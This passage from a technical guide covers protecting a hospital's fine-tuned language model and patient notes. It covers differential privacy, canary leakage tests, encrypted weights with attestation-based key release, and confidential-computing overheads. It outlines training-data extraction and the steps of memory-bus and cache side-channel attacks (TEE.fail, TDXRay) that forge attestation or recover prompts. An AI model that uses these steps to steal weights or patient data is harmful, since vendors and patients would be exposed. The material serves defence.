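| No differential privacy | 0.52 |
| Epsilon 6 | 0.33 |
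| Epsilon 4 | 0.29 |
| Epsilon 2 | 0.26 |

The best result at epsilon 6 came from training two larger private models and using them to teach a small one. This took 38 to 49 hours, compared with three for ordinary training. Training on artificial notes generated by a private model did worse, with an F1 of about 0.22 at every epsilon. A 70-billion-parameter model might lose less performance, since larger models tend to tolerate the noise better, but the hospital should test this before relying on it.

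Results for generated text look better at first. *PrivMedChat* (2026) trained a medical chatbot and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0. Private training reduced it to between 24.3 and 25.3, keeping most of the improvement.

But a model can predict text well and still get facts wrong. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in articles it generated. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, compared with 33.8% after training with differential privacy at epsilon 16 and 31.6% at epsilon 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at epsilon 8 did not measurably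 improve its accuracy on these topics. On science articles, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but still made more false claims. A hospital that tested a private adapter only on perplexity could therefore deploy one that makes more false claims.

With losses like these, the wards have little reason to use private training for an adapter that only they can query, since ward staff may already read many of the notes. Private training makes more sense if the hospital wants to share the adapter with its billing department or another hospital. In either case, facts about a patient should come from the record the doctor puts in the prompt, and the adapter needs to learn only how the hospital writes its summaries.

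### Restricting who can query each adapter

Without differential privacy, access rules matter more. The server should choose the adapter based on the user's login and ignore any adapter named in the request, so that a billing clerk can't switch to the wards' version. An adapter should be open only to people who are allowed to read most of the notes it was trained on. If only the HIV clinic's staff may read its notes, the clinic needs its own adapter, or its notes should be left out of training.

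The server should also return only text, without the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Many membership attacks use these probabilities, and a doctor never needs them. Hiding them makes the attacks harder, though attackers can still use the answers alone.

Limiting requests is especially useful against bulk extraction. In the tampered-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each of at least 50 opening words, or at least 100,000 answers. A single ward account limited to 50 requests a day would need more than five years to collect that many. A targeted question about one patient takes far fewer requests, so the hospital also needs to review its logs for people who repeatedly ask about patients they don't treat.

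### Testing with planted records

The hospital can measure leakage with canaries, which are invented records planted in the training data. Staff write 2,000 fictional patient notes with the same program, choose 1,000 at random for training and hold back the rest. They should train a separate test copy of the adapter so the fictional patients don't affect real summaries.

After training, staff measure how well the model predicts each note. They set a threshold that only one of the 1,000 notes held back from training passes, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and count how many of the notes planted in the training data pass. At epsilon 2, the differential privacy bound allows about seven. If 60 passed, chance would be unlikely to explain the result even in a sample this small, and staff should look for a mistake in the private training software. Without differential privacy there is no fixed limit,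 but staff can compare the count before and after a change, such as removing duplicates or halving the number of passes over the training data.

Another test for memorised details plants fictional patient records, called canaries, in the training data, each with a random six-digit number. After training, staff rank each planted number against the other 999,999 possibilities by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model has memorised nothing, the planted numbers will rank near 500,000th on average. If one ranks first, an attacker could probably extract it. Planting some canaries once and others ten times shows how much repetition increases memorisation.

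A successful attack proves a leak, but a failed one shows only that this attack did not work on these records. Real notes with unusual stories or many near-copies may be easier to recover than the records tested, so staff should also run the 50-token extraction test on a sample of real notes.

### Deleting a patient from the model

If a patient withdraws consent, deleting their note from storage does not change adapters already trained on it. Each training step spreads the note's influence over millions of weights, and later steps build on the result, so no part of an adapter holds only that patient's data.

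Training a model on new text doesn't reliably remove text it has already memorised. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of what medical models had memorised in an earlier stage of training remained after fine-tuning on new tasks. Developers have proposed unlearning methods, which adjust the weights to make a chosen record less likely to appear. But a model that no longer repeats a record when asked may still hold it, and a different prompt or further fine-tuning may recover it.

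The dependable remedy is to retrain without the record. Retraining a full 70-billion-parameter model could be prohibitively expensive, but the hospital needs to rebuild only a small adapter. It must start from the original base model, because an adapter built on last night's version would inherit the deleted note. It must also delete every older adapter trained on the note, including backups and the previous version it keeps for quick rollback.

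Nightly training without differential privacy can therefore remove a patient's data by the next morning. With differential privacy, each extra run uses up some of the remaining patients' epsilon, so the hospital should reserve part of its yearly total for deletions. If it must remove someone's data after using up that total, it can withdraw the adapter and serve the base model until the next planned run.

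## Encrypting the model and releasing its keys

Rules about who may query an adapter do not help if someone copies the file and runs it on another machine. Encrypting the file does help, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Survey of Storage Mechanism Security Threats for Large Language Models* that models on local servers and devices are often stored unencrypted.

The stakes are highest when the main model is secret too. Suppose the hospital replaces its public model with a closed one of the same size from an outside vendor. The vendor wants the hospital to be able to run the model but not copy it.

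### Packing the weights

The vendor prepares the model before it leaves the vendor's own systems.

1. **Encrypt the files.** The vendor's software generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it. The usual cipher is AES, a symmetric method, often in a mode called GCM that also detects changes to the encrypted data. GCM can handle only about 64 GiB in one operation, so the software has to encrypt a 140 GB model in at least three pieces.
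2. **Wrap the data key.** The software encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key, which stays in a key management service. The wrapped data key is useless without the master key, so it can travel with the weights.
3. **Sign the package.** The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a format for this, which OpenSSF (2025) describes. The signer lists a fingerprint of every file and signs the whole list once, so an intruder can't swap a small configuration file and leave the weights alone. Signing the encrypted files lets the hospital check the package before anyone releases a key.
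4. **Ship it.** NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* gives three routes: inside the disk image of the virtual machine that will run the model, on encrypted storage, or as a download after that machine starts.
5. **Destroy the unencrypted copies.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a leftover copy is an easier target than the encrypted one. Once the copies are gone, losing the master key means losing the model, so the vendor needs an offline backup of that key.

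With two keys, a routine change of master key doesn't require encrypting the 140 GB of weights again. The service only unwraps the 32-byte data key and wraps it again with the new master key. If the old master key has leaked, this is not enough, because the thief can use it to unwrap any data key that was shipped with a package. The vendor must then encrypt the weights again with a new data key. This protects only the new copies, since a thief who kept the old package can still read it.

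### Checking the machine before it gets the key

The hospital's server cannot read the package when it arrives. It has to ask a key broker, a service that hands out keys only after checking attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference design last updated in June 2026, sets out the procedure for a virtual machine whose memory the host's administrators cannot read. With the sealed delivery that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, it works like this:

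1. **Challenge.** The virtual machine requests the key, and the broker answers with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The machine's evidence must include the nonce, so an attacker can't record a good response today and replay it tomorrow from a machine running altered software.
2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. These fingerprints are the measurements. A change to the kernel, a driver, the serving software or a security setting changes them.
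3. **Hardware signature.** The processor signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that software cannot read. Each accelerator signs evidence about itself in the same way.
4. **Certificates.** The broker follows a chain of certificates from each chip's key back to the chip's maker. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any of them, for example after discovering a flaw.
5. **Comparison.** The broker compares the measurements with an approved list. It refuses old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, and any machine with a required security feature switched off.
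6. **Sealed delivery.** The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys for this launch and includes the public one in its signed evidence. The broker obtains the unwrapped data key and encrypts it with that public key. An attacker who forwards another machine's evidence receives only a sealed key that they can't open.

The virtual machine then decrypts the weights into protected memory and begins to accept requests.

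The evidence has to cover both the processor and the accelerators. Intel explains that an accelerator's protected environment relies on the processor's, which establishes trust in the accelerator and manages the data sent to it. For the wards, the broker should therefore check the processor and all four accelerators.

NVIDIA offers a cloud service that checks accelerator evidence and returns a signed result. The hospital's server can reach only approved outside addresses, so staff must either approve the service's address or use a local verifier. Intel's attestation service supports local verification.

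Staff should test refusals as carefully as successful starts. The acceptance tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* include checks that the system blocks a changed software image, an accelerator with its protected mode off, out-of-date certificate data, and an attempt to run commands inside the live container.

Who controls the broker matters as much as the checks. In NVIDIA's version for virtual machines, the vendor loads its keys and release policy into a key management system on the customer's premises. This can work offline, but a hospital administrator who can edit the policy can approve a program that copies the weights. The vendor should keep sole control of the policy or run the broker itself. If the vendor runs the broker, the hospital can't start the model when its connection to the vendor is down.

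A customer can also use attestation to check a provider. Cohere, which sells language models, supplies a proxy that runs on the customer's side. The proxy sends the model's server a fresh challenge and compares the evidence the server returns with an approved policy. The customer still has to trust the proxy, which comes from the same company as the model.

### Choosing where to keep the master key

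Storing a master key in an ordinary software service is cheapest, but anyone who controls the machine can copy the key from memory. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, uses keys internally and does not export them in readable form. An accelerator can also protect a key with its root of trust, which is a secret built into the chip and the circuits and firmware that use it.

| Where the key is | Who could copy it | Who could misuse it | If the hardware fails |
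|---|---|---|---|
| Software key service | Anyone who controls the machine | Anyone who can edit the release policy | Restore a backup |
| Hardware security module | Nobody, unless the device has a flaw | Anyone who can edit the release policy | Use a second module that holds the same key |
| Accelerator's root of trust | Nobody, unless the chip has a flaw | Approved software on that chip, if it has a flaw | The key is gone, and the vendor must prepare the model for another chip |

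A hardware security module doesn't stop an intruder who can change the policy, because the module unwraps data keys for whoever the policy allows. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. The hospital needs the key for a few minutes each morning, so the broker could refuse requests at other hours unless two people approve an emergency restart. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a log of every release and refusal, with the key's identifier and the policy version but never the key itself, so a release at midnight would stand out.

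A key that exists only inside the accelerator gives the strongest protection from administrators, because programs on the host then handle only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The top two levels, meant for models whose theft would be dangerous, require protected hardware to generate and keep the keys.

But this replaces trust in administrators with trust in the chip's maker. The security company CENSUS evaluated attestation on rented servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 accelerators. The main steps worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify the firmware that the checks depend on.

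NVIDIA's design uses the accelerator's root of trust to sign evidence and delivers the model key to the virtual machine on the main processor. Combining this with a hardware security module for the master key is sensible for the hospital's vendor, because the module can be backed up and moved, while a key tied to one accelerator is lost when that accelerator breaks.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

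The vendor and the hospital also need to agree on which software and hardware the broker should accept. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, proposed a standard file for such agreements, called the Weight Custody Manifest. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

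The manifest identifies the weights, the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker separately stores the identity of the manifest it must follow. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest with weak requirements, sign it correctly with their own keys and submit it with a request.

The standard also requires the machine to renew its permission at set intervals after the broker releases the key. If the permission lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and erase the key. If the interval is one hour and the vendor cancels the hospital's licence at noon, the server should stop by one o'clock. A broker failure lasting more than an hour would also stop the server, even during working hours.

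Renewal also requires a clock that administrators can't turn back. Siddique warns that changing a status in a Python program doesn't prove that the memory has been cleared. The decrypted weights must also be erased, because once they are in memory the model can run without the key.

OPAQUE supplies 91 conformance checks, which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and the records linking a model to others derived from it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* breaks them down into 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks at four levels. They leave several things untested:

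- **Real processor certificates.** The checks use artificial certificates in place of those from chip makers.
- **Accelerator signatures.** No check verifies an accelerator's evidence cryptographically.
- **The vendor's own installation.** Passing shows that the reference code makes the right decisions, and confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine that will run the model.

The checks are also a self-test and have not been independently certified. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which is better evidence that the protocol works on real chips. The public demonstration runs only in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. It releases the key for an approved measurement and refuses it for a changed one.

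Even a complete test of the protocol would leave two gaps. Attestation does not stop an approved serving program from exporting its weights if the program is able to do so. And if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, which physical attacks have made possible, the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's signatures from the chip's.

### Keeping approvals up to date

Routine maintenance can leave the hospital unable to decrypt its own model. A new driver changes the server's measurements, and the broker then withholds the key until someone approves the new values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore tells operators to update the reference values before releasing production keys, and to keep the old values in case they have to undo the update.

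The hospital's rule for urgent flaws allows three days for a patch, so its contract should oblige the vendor to approve new measurements within that time. Once the patch is working, the broker should reject the old measurements, although staff can keep a record of them. If the broker keeps accepting them, an intruder can start the old version of the software, exploit the flaw that the patch fixed, and still receive the key.

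### Adapters and checkpoints

The hospital owns its adapters no matter who supplies the main model, so it has to protect them itself. It also has to protect checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training job's state that let it resume after a crash. RAND recommends cryptographic protection for weights while they are being generated as well as in storage. A rule that covers only finished models would leave checkpoints unprotected.

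These files add up quickly. Suppose the hospital uses LoRA at rank 16 on two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns in each of the model's 80 layers. The finished adapter has about 42 million numbers, which take up 84 MB at two bytes each. A checkpoint typically also holds two running averages of recent gradients for each trained weight, so at four bytes per number it takes up about 500 MB. An eight-hour nightly run that saves a checkpoint every half-hour leaves 16 of them, or 8 GB of data derived from patient notes.

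A key service can dispose of training checkpoints just as regularly as they are created. Each evening it gives the training job a new data key, which the job uses to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to disk. Once the promotion account has collected the finished adapter, the service destroys the key, making all 16 checkpoints unreadable, including any copies that a backup program made overnight.

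The approved adapter gets its own data key, which the service releases only to the serving account of the right department. An intruder in the billing office's virtual machine could not decrypt the wards' adapter, even after finding it on a shared disk. Separate keys also help when a patient withdraws consent, because destroying the keys of every adapter trained on that patient's notes makes those adapters unreadable, even in forgotten backups, as long as nobody has kept a key or an unencrypted copy.

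Wang and colleagues warn that encrypting models all the way from supplier to server complicates deployment and can cause delays where models change often. At 5 GB a second, encrypting the 84 MB nightly adapter takes about 17 milliseconds, far less time than the tests and human approval it already needs. If the hospital trained all 70 billion weights, each checkpoint would be about 840 GB and take almost three minutes to encrypt.

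The hospital can start protecting adapters without attestation by using an ordinary key service on another machine that checks the account making each request. This protects the adapters from other tenants and anyone who steals a disk. Protecting them from the server's own administrators also requires protected hardware.

### Preparing to replace an algorithm

All of this depends on cryptographic methods that may be weaker than experts believe. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

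By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Nobody had deployed HAWK, a signature method. Neither case is a reason to distrust AES encryption on the hospital's files, but both show that it is risky to build a platform whose algorithms nobody can change.

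The consequences of a weakness depend on what the algorithm is used for. If the signature method failed, an attacker could forge a package, but the hospital could switch methods and sign everything again. A failure in the public-key method that seals the data key would be harder to repair, because someone who had copied the encrypted model and recorded the key's delivery years earlier could then recover the key and read the model. The vendor can reduce this risk now by sealing keys with two different methods at once, so that an attacker has to break both.

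Each package should name its algorithms and key versions so that they are easier to replace. The hospital's software should accept only those on its own approved list, because an attacker could otherwise relabel a package to use a weak method. During a changeover, the vendor can sign with both the old and new methods, and the hospital can require both signatures.

Decrypting 140 GB of weights and encrypting them again with a new method takes about a minute at 5 GB a second each way. Finding every old copy is harder. Chips may be harder still to change, since the signature method used for attestation can be fixed in the hardware. Before buying a server, the hospital should ask whether a firmware update could replace that method.

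### Decrypting once, at start-up

At 5 GB a second, the server needs 28 seconds to decrypt the 140 GB model. The hospital restarts its serving software every morning, so the server decrypts each copy of the model once a day. The wards and the billing office have separate copies, and decrypting one after the other would take 56 seconds. NVIDIA advises using version 3.5.0 or later of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, because it uses newer processor instructions to encrypt faster.

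The delay may be shorter in practice, because the server can decrypt one part of the file while it reads the next. If the disk supplied only 3 GB a second, loading would take about 47 seconds even without encryption, and decryption would add almost nothing.

File encryption also adds no overhead to each request, because the weights stay decrypted in memory for the rest of the day. The server has to keep them decrypted because the model reads all 140 GB for every token it produces. Decrypting them each time at 5 GB a second would make a 500-token discharge summary take almost four hours. Some methods compute directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not yet fast or scalable enough for serving. Therefore, unless the hardware protects the server's memory, an administrator can wait for the broker to release the key and then copy the decrypted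 weights from memory.

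## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), which vendors usually sell as confidential computing, is meant to keep administrators from reading the decrypted weights and prompts in the server's memory.

### Protecting a prompt on its way through the server

The ward doctor's prompt arrives in a confidential virtual machine, where the serving software runs. The processor encrypts everything this virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

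The accelerators can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual way to get the prompt to them. The software puts an encrypted copy of the data in a bounce buffer, an ordinary area of memory that anyone controlling the host can see. The accelerator fetches the copy and decrypts it, and answers return the same way.

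Inside the accelerator, the data is isolated but not encrypted. According to ACM Queue, NVIDIA's Hopper chips set aside a protected region of their memory, and hardware firewalls block the main processor and neighbouring accelerators from reading it. The chip can then compute on the data at full speed.

A model spread over several accelerators also sends partial results between them for every token. NVIDIA's two most recent widely tested generations differ mainly in how they treat these links:

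| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Path between processor and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Isolated, probably not encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell chips encrypt accelerator memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that they do, but had no Blackwell chip to test. Verma and Drean (2026) tested Blackwell and say in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the memory is unencrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) also say in *CloakLM* that it is unencrypted.

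Hopper's multi-accelerator mode puts all eight chips into one confidential virtual machine, according to Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. The hospital wants separate four-accelerator virtual machines for the wards and the billing office, so on Hopper it would have to give up either that separation or the protection from administrators. Blackwell supports protected groups of up to eight accelerators, and the hospital should have its vendor demonstrate two groups of four before it buys. If the hospital's current 80 GB accelerators are A100s, an older model, they don't support confidential computing.

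### What protection costs during serving

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss shrank with longer prompts and with more simultaneous requests.

They also ran models on Intel processors without any accelerator. On a single processor, protection generally reduced throughput by less than 10%. Spreading a model over two processors increased the loss to 12–24%, and a 70-billion-parameter model, which needed both, generated text more slowly than a reading speed of one word every 200 milliseconds. Protected processors can be cheaper for a small model with few users, but the hospital's model needs accelerators. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, which matters more for the comparison between processors and accelerators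 than for the H100 figures.

In a 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA advertises inference performance of "up to 98%" of normal speed. It tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a server with B300 accelerators, handling 4 to 256 requests at once. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. The advertised figure is therefore near the best case, but the largest loss is still no higher than the ETH Zurich range.

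Verma and Drean found much larger losses on the same type of accelerator. They work at Tinfoil, a company that serves models inside TEEs, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. With vLLM, which nobody had adapted for protected hardware, the time between tokens rose by about 30% on a busy server and more than doubled on a quiet one. With an engine that NVIDIA had adapted, the increase could be as small as 1%. NVIDIA's benchmark also used an adapted engine, so the results are compatible. Most of Verma and Drean's figures come from a single run in each mode, which is enough to show a doubling but not to distinguish a 1% increase from a 3% one.

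### Why small jobs lose more

Calculations inside a protected accelerator run at almost normal speed. The delays come from communication, because the processor has to signal the accelerator to start each small program, and generating a single token can require hundreds or thousands of these starts. Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds per start on a B300 without protection and 26 microseconds with it.

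If producing a token takes 500 separate starts, protection adds about 9 milliseconds. That is a 47% delay when the step normally takes 20 milliseconds, but only 16% when the server is handling many requests together and the step takes 60 milliseconds. Engines can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of starts once and replaying it with a single command.

Reading each finished token back from the accelerator also causes a delay. Normally the processor requests the copy and prepares the next step while it waits. With protection on, the request can block the processor until the copy is complete, leaving the accelerator idle. The adapted engines assign the copying to a separate worker so the main scheduler can continue.

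Exchanges between accelerators also take 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and almost that much longer on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt them. A model with 80 layers typically needs two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token. That adds about 2 milliseconds per token, or one second over a 500-token discharge summary.

These fixed overheads explain why larger batches usually reduce the slowdown, but some results don't follow this pattern. In NVIDIA's test with shorter prompts, the slowdown grew from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256. The hospital should therefore measure the slowdown with its own serving engine and a typical day's requests.

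Protection also slows large transfers. The method that is normally fastest for copying data to a B300 drops from 55.7 GB a second to between 4 and 11 GB a second with protection on. The ordinary method drops from 19.2 to 15.0 GB a second, which makes it the faster of the two. Over one such connection, loading the hospital's 140 GB model would take about 9 seconds by the ordinary method and 13 to 35 seconds by the other. A newer standard called TDISP lets the accelerator access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection. It needs support from both chips and the operating system, and Verma and Drean wrote in June 2026 that Linux did not yet support it.

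All these accelerator measurements come from NVIDIA chips and don't apply to Chinese ones. A hospital buying an appliance with a Chinese accelerator should ask the vendor which parts of the prompt's path are encrypted, whether the accelerator can sign evidence about itself, and who outside the company has tested both.

### The hospital's extra hardware

Protection slows fine-tuning more than it slows well-adapted serving. Verma and Drean's closest match to the hospital's nightly job is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on eight B300s. Protection reduced its throughput by 29.7% with LoRA and by 21.0% when they trained all the weights. LoRA does less calculation per step but needs much of the same communication, so delays take up a larger share of the time. The pattern was the same on Hopper, where a 31-billion-parameter model lost 32.3% with LoRA and 18.0% with full training.

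To make up for a loss, the hospital has to divide its present capacity by the share of speed that remains:

- **Serving, with a 7.5% loss:** 8 ÷ 0.925 = 8.6 accelerators
- **Nightly LoRA training, with a 29.7% loss:** 8 ÷ 0.703 = 11.4 accelerators

Serving therefore needs about two thirds of an extra accelerator, and only at the busiest times. The hospital can probably accept slightly slower answers for those few minutes. Training would need four more accelerators to finish in the same time, assuming speed rises in proportion to their number. Without them, an eight-hour run would take almost eleven and a half hours. A run started at 8 p.m. would end at about 7:20 a.m., leaving little time to test the adapter before the morning shift.

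The hospital could train every second night instead, or use fewer notes. It could also use the protected hardware only for serving, but then an administrator could read patient notes from memory during training.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in 2025 exploited a weakness in how server processors encrypt main memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This lets a processor protect very large memories quickly, but it also lets an observer notice when a value repeats at that address.

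Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Device | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Costs under €50 and alters signals to older DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected memory |
| WireTap | Costs under $1,000 and reads DDR4 traffic | Extracted an Intel attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Costs under $1,000 and reads newer DDR5 traffic | Extracted attestation keys on Intel and other private keys on AMD |

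Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same cells, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they are allowed to use. KU Leuven, where some of the attack's developers work, says brief access to the motherboard is enough and maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. WireTap only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its developers built the device from second-hand electronics. The 45-minute figure comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SGX is an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

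Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the listening method to current servers. It works roughly like this:

1. The attacker installs the interposer and changes the host's operating-system kernel so that the data they want passes through the memory module they are watching.
2. They make the processor sign something. The signing program first fills a table with values that anyone can calculate, then uses entries from it in an order that depends on a secret number.
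3. They record what each table entry looks like when encrypted, and recognise the entries as the program uses them.
4. The order of the entries reveals the secret number, from which the attacker can calculate the signing key.

With that key, an attacker can sign false evidence that any machine is properly protected. Chuang and colleagues combined such false evidence with genuine evidence from an accelerator in a different computer, and passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running their programs with no protection.

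*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attack requires both physical access and control of the host's kernel. An administrator with a key to the server room could therefore carry it out, but a visitor who slips in for a minute could not.

### When the attacker owns the building

The chip makers don't plan to fix these attacks. Intel says its memory encryption isn't meant to stop attackers with physical access to the memory bus. It says an integrity mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against Battering RAM's method, and it advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine before trusting it. Intel's later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps the same position for DDR5 servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation.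 According to Chutes, NVIDIA also treats a physical tap on the links between Hopper accelerators as out of scope.

This position is reasonable for a large cloud data centre with guards, cameras and separate teams for hardware and software. Customers there mainly fear a stolen administrator password or a curious engineer working remotely, and neither gives an attacker physical access to the memory modules.

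A TEE gives much weaker protection to a model in an appliance that the customer controls. Suppose a vendor installs its 140 GB model on a server in the hospital's basement and relies on a TEE to stop the hospital from copying it. The hospital owns the server, controls the kernel and can open the case, so it has all the access that the TEE.fail attack requires. The equipment for the attack costs less than $1,000, while the model may have cost millions to train. The TEE makes copying harder and more obviously deliberate, but it can't prevent it.

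Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in physically secure places. That would stop a thief from using a key extracted from another machine. It doesn't help the vendor here, because the processor the vendor has to approve is in the hospital's basement.

The hospital's own patient data is safer. An outsider would have to take over the host and also get into a locked room, and an administrator has easier ways to reach that data. A locked case and a rule that nobody enters the server room alone are sensible, inexpensive precautions.

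Services already running in TEEs differ in the same way. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages while hiding them from both the cloud provider and Meta. Google and Microsoft are building services on similar hardware. Dstack, a tool from Phala Network, uses the same kinds of chips, but networks in its part of the industry often let anyone's machine join if it presents valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues broke dstack's guarantees because the person running the machine can also be the attacker. Meta's design is safer against this attack if someone independent of the company's software teams guards the servers, and its users have to rely on that independent protection as well as on the chips.

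Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) could undermine SEV-SNP by making the chip's security processor read outdated data. The hospital therefore still needs to install firmware updates promptly when it uses a TEE.

### Reading a prompt from its table lookups

Memory encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program uses. An attacker who can see which parts are used can reconstruct a prompt, because software splits text into tokens by looking up each piece in a table.

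To process the word "fever", the tokenizer looks up its letters in one table, then looks up neighbouring pairs, such as "f" and "e", in a second table that lists which pairs to join and in what order. It repeats the pair lookups until no pair can be joined. The same word always causes the same lookups, and each table entry stays at the same address until the software restarts.

Lee and colleagues describe TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX that recovers users' prompts by tracking memory lookups. The attacker controls the host but can't read the virtual machine's memory. They can still detect each lookup through the host's control over memory and timing differences in the processor's cache. They first send their own prompts to learn which address holds the entry for each piece of text. When a user sends a prompt, the attacker records the addresses looked up and works out the text. The reconstructed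 prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

This gap is more serious for the hospital than the bus attacks, since an administrator could exploit it remotely. Restarting the software every morning moves the tables, but the attacker can find them again. AMD's position on such leaks is similar to its position on physical attacks. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, it places the side channels it discusses out of scope and tells software developers to avoid them in their own code.

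The model's answers can leak in a similar way when the software turns tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) shows this happening through the processor's cache on ordinary, locally hosted systems, including the AI agent OpenClaw. Many applications share a few tokenizer libraries, so one working attack can affect many of them.

The general defence is oblivious RAM, which rearranges data and adds false reads so that the pattern of lookups reveals nothing. A standard version made the tokenizer 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first token. OTRO, Lee and colleagues' system, reduces the cost by taking advantage of the fact that the tables never change:

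1. It keeps about 26 to 40 copies of the tables, each in a different secret order.
2. For each lookup, it reads one position in the current copy. If it has read that entry before, it takes the entry from a small private store and reads a dummy position, so an observer never sees a repeat.
3. After 16,000 to 20,000 lookups, it switches to another copy and reshuffles the used one in the background.
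4. It splits a long prompt into chunks, so the accelerator can process one while the tokenizer prepares the next.

On an H100 with protection on, OTRO roughly doubled the wait for the first token on 2,000-word prompts, to about 260 milliseconds. On 100,000-word prompts, it was 2% to 4% faster than the unprotected tokenizer for three of the four models, but the comparison is skewed in OTRO's favor because the unprotected version did not process prompts in chunks. The fourth model processed prompts faster than the reshuffling could run, so its first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on longer prompts. In a test with many simultaneous requests, total throughput stayed within about 2% of normal.

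The tables take 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra main memory, which any server with eight accelerators can spare. OTRO hides the lookups but not the prompt's length or processing time. When Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker knew a prompt was one of 20,000 candidates, its length alone narrowed them to about 46 on average. That could matter if staff often send the same standard questions, but an attacker can't reconstruct a new patient record from its length.

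### CloakLM for servers without full protection

Many accelerators have no confidential mode. CloakLM is meant to make weights stolen from their memory harder to use. Serving software normally stores a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins and reassemble the model.

CloakLM disrupts this by loading the layers in random order, scattering their contents over the accelerator's memory in 2 MB pages, and filling the connection to the processor with meaningless traffic to slow copying. The serving software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model produces the same answers at about the same speed.

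Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S accelerators, against an attacker who already knew the model's design. Without CloakLM, the attacker rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours; with it, the attacker could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM also slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which would add about two and a half minutes for each copy of the hospital's model.

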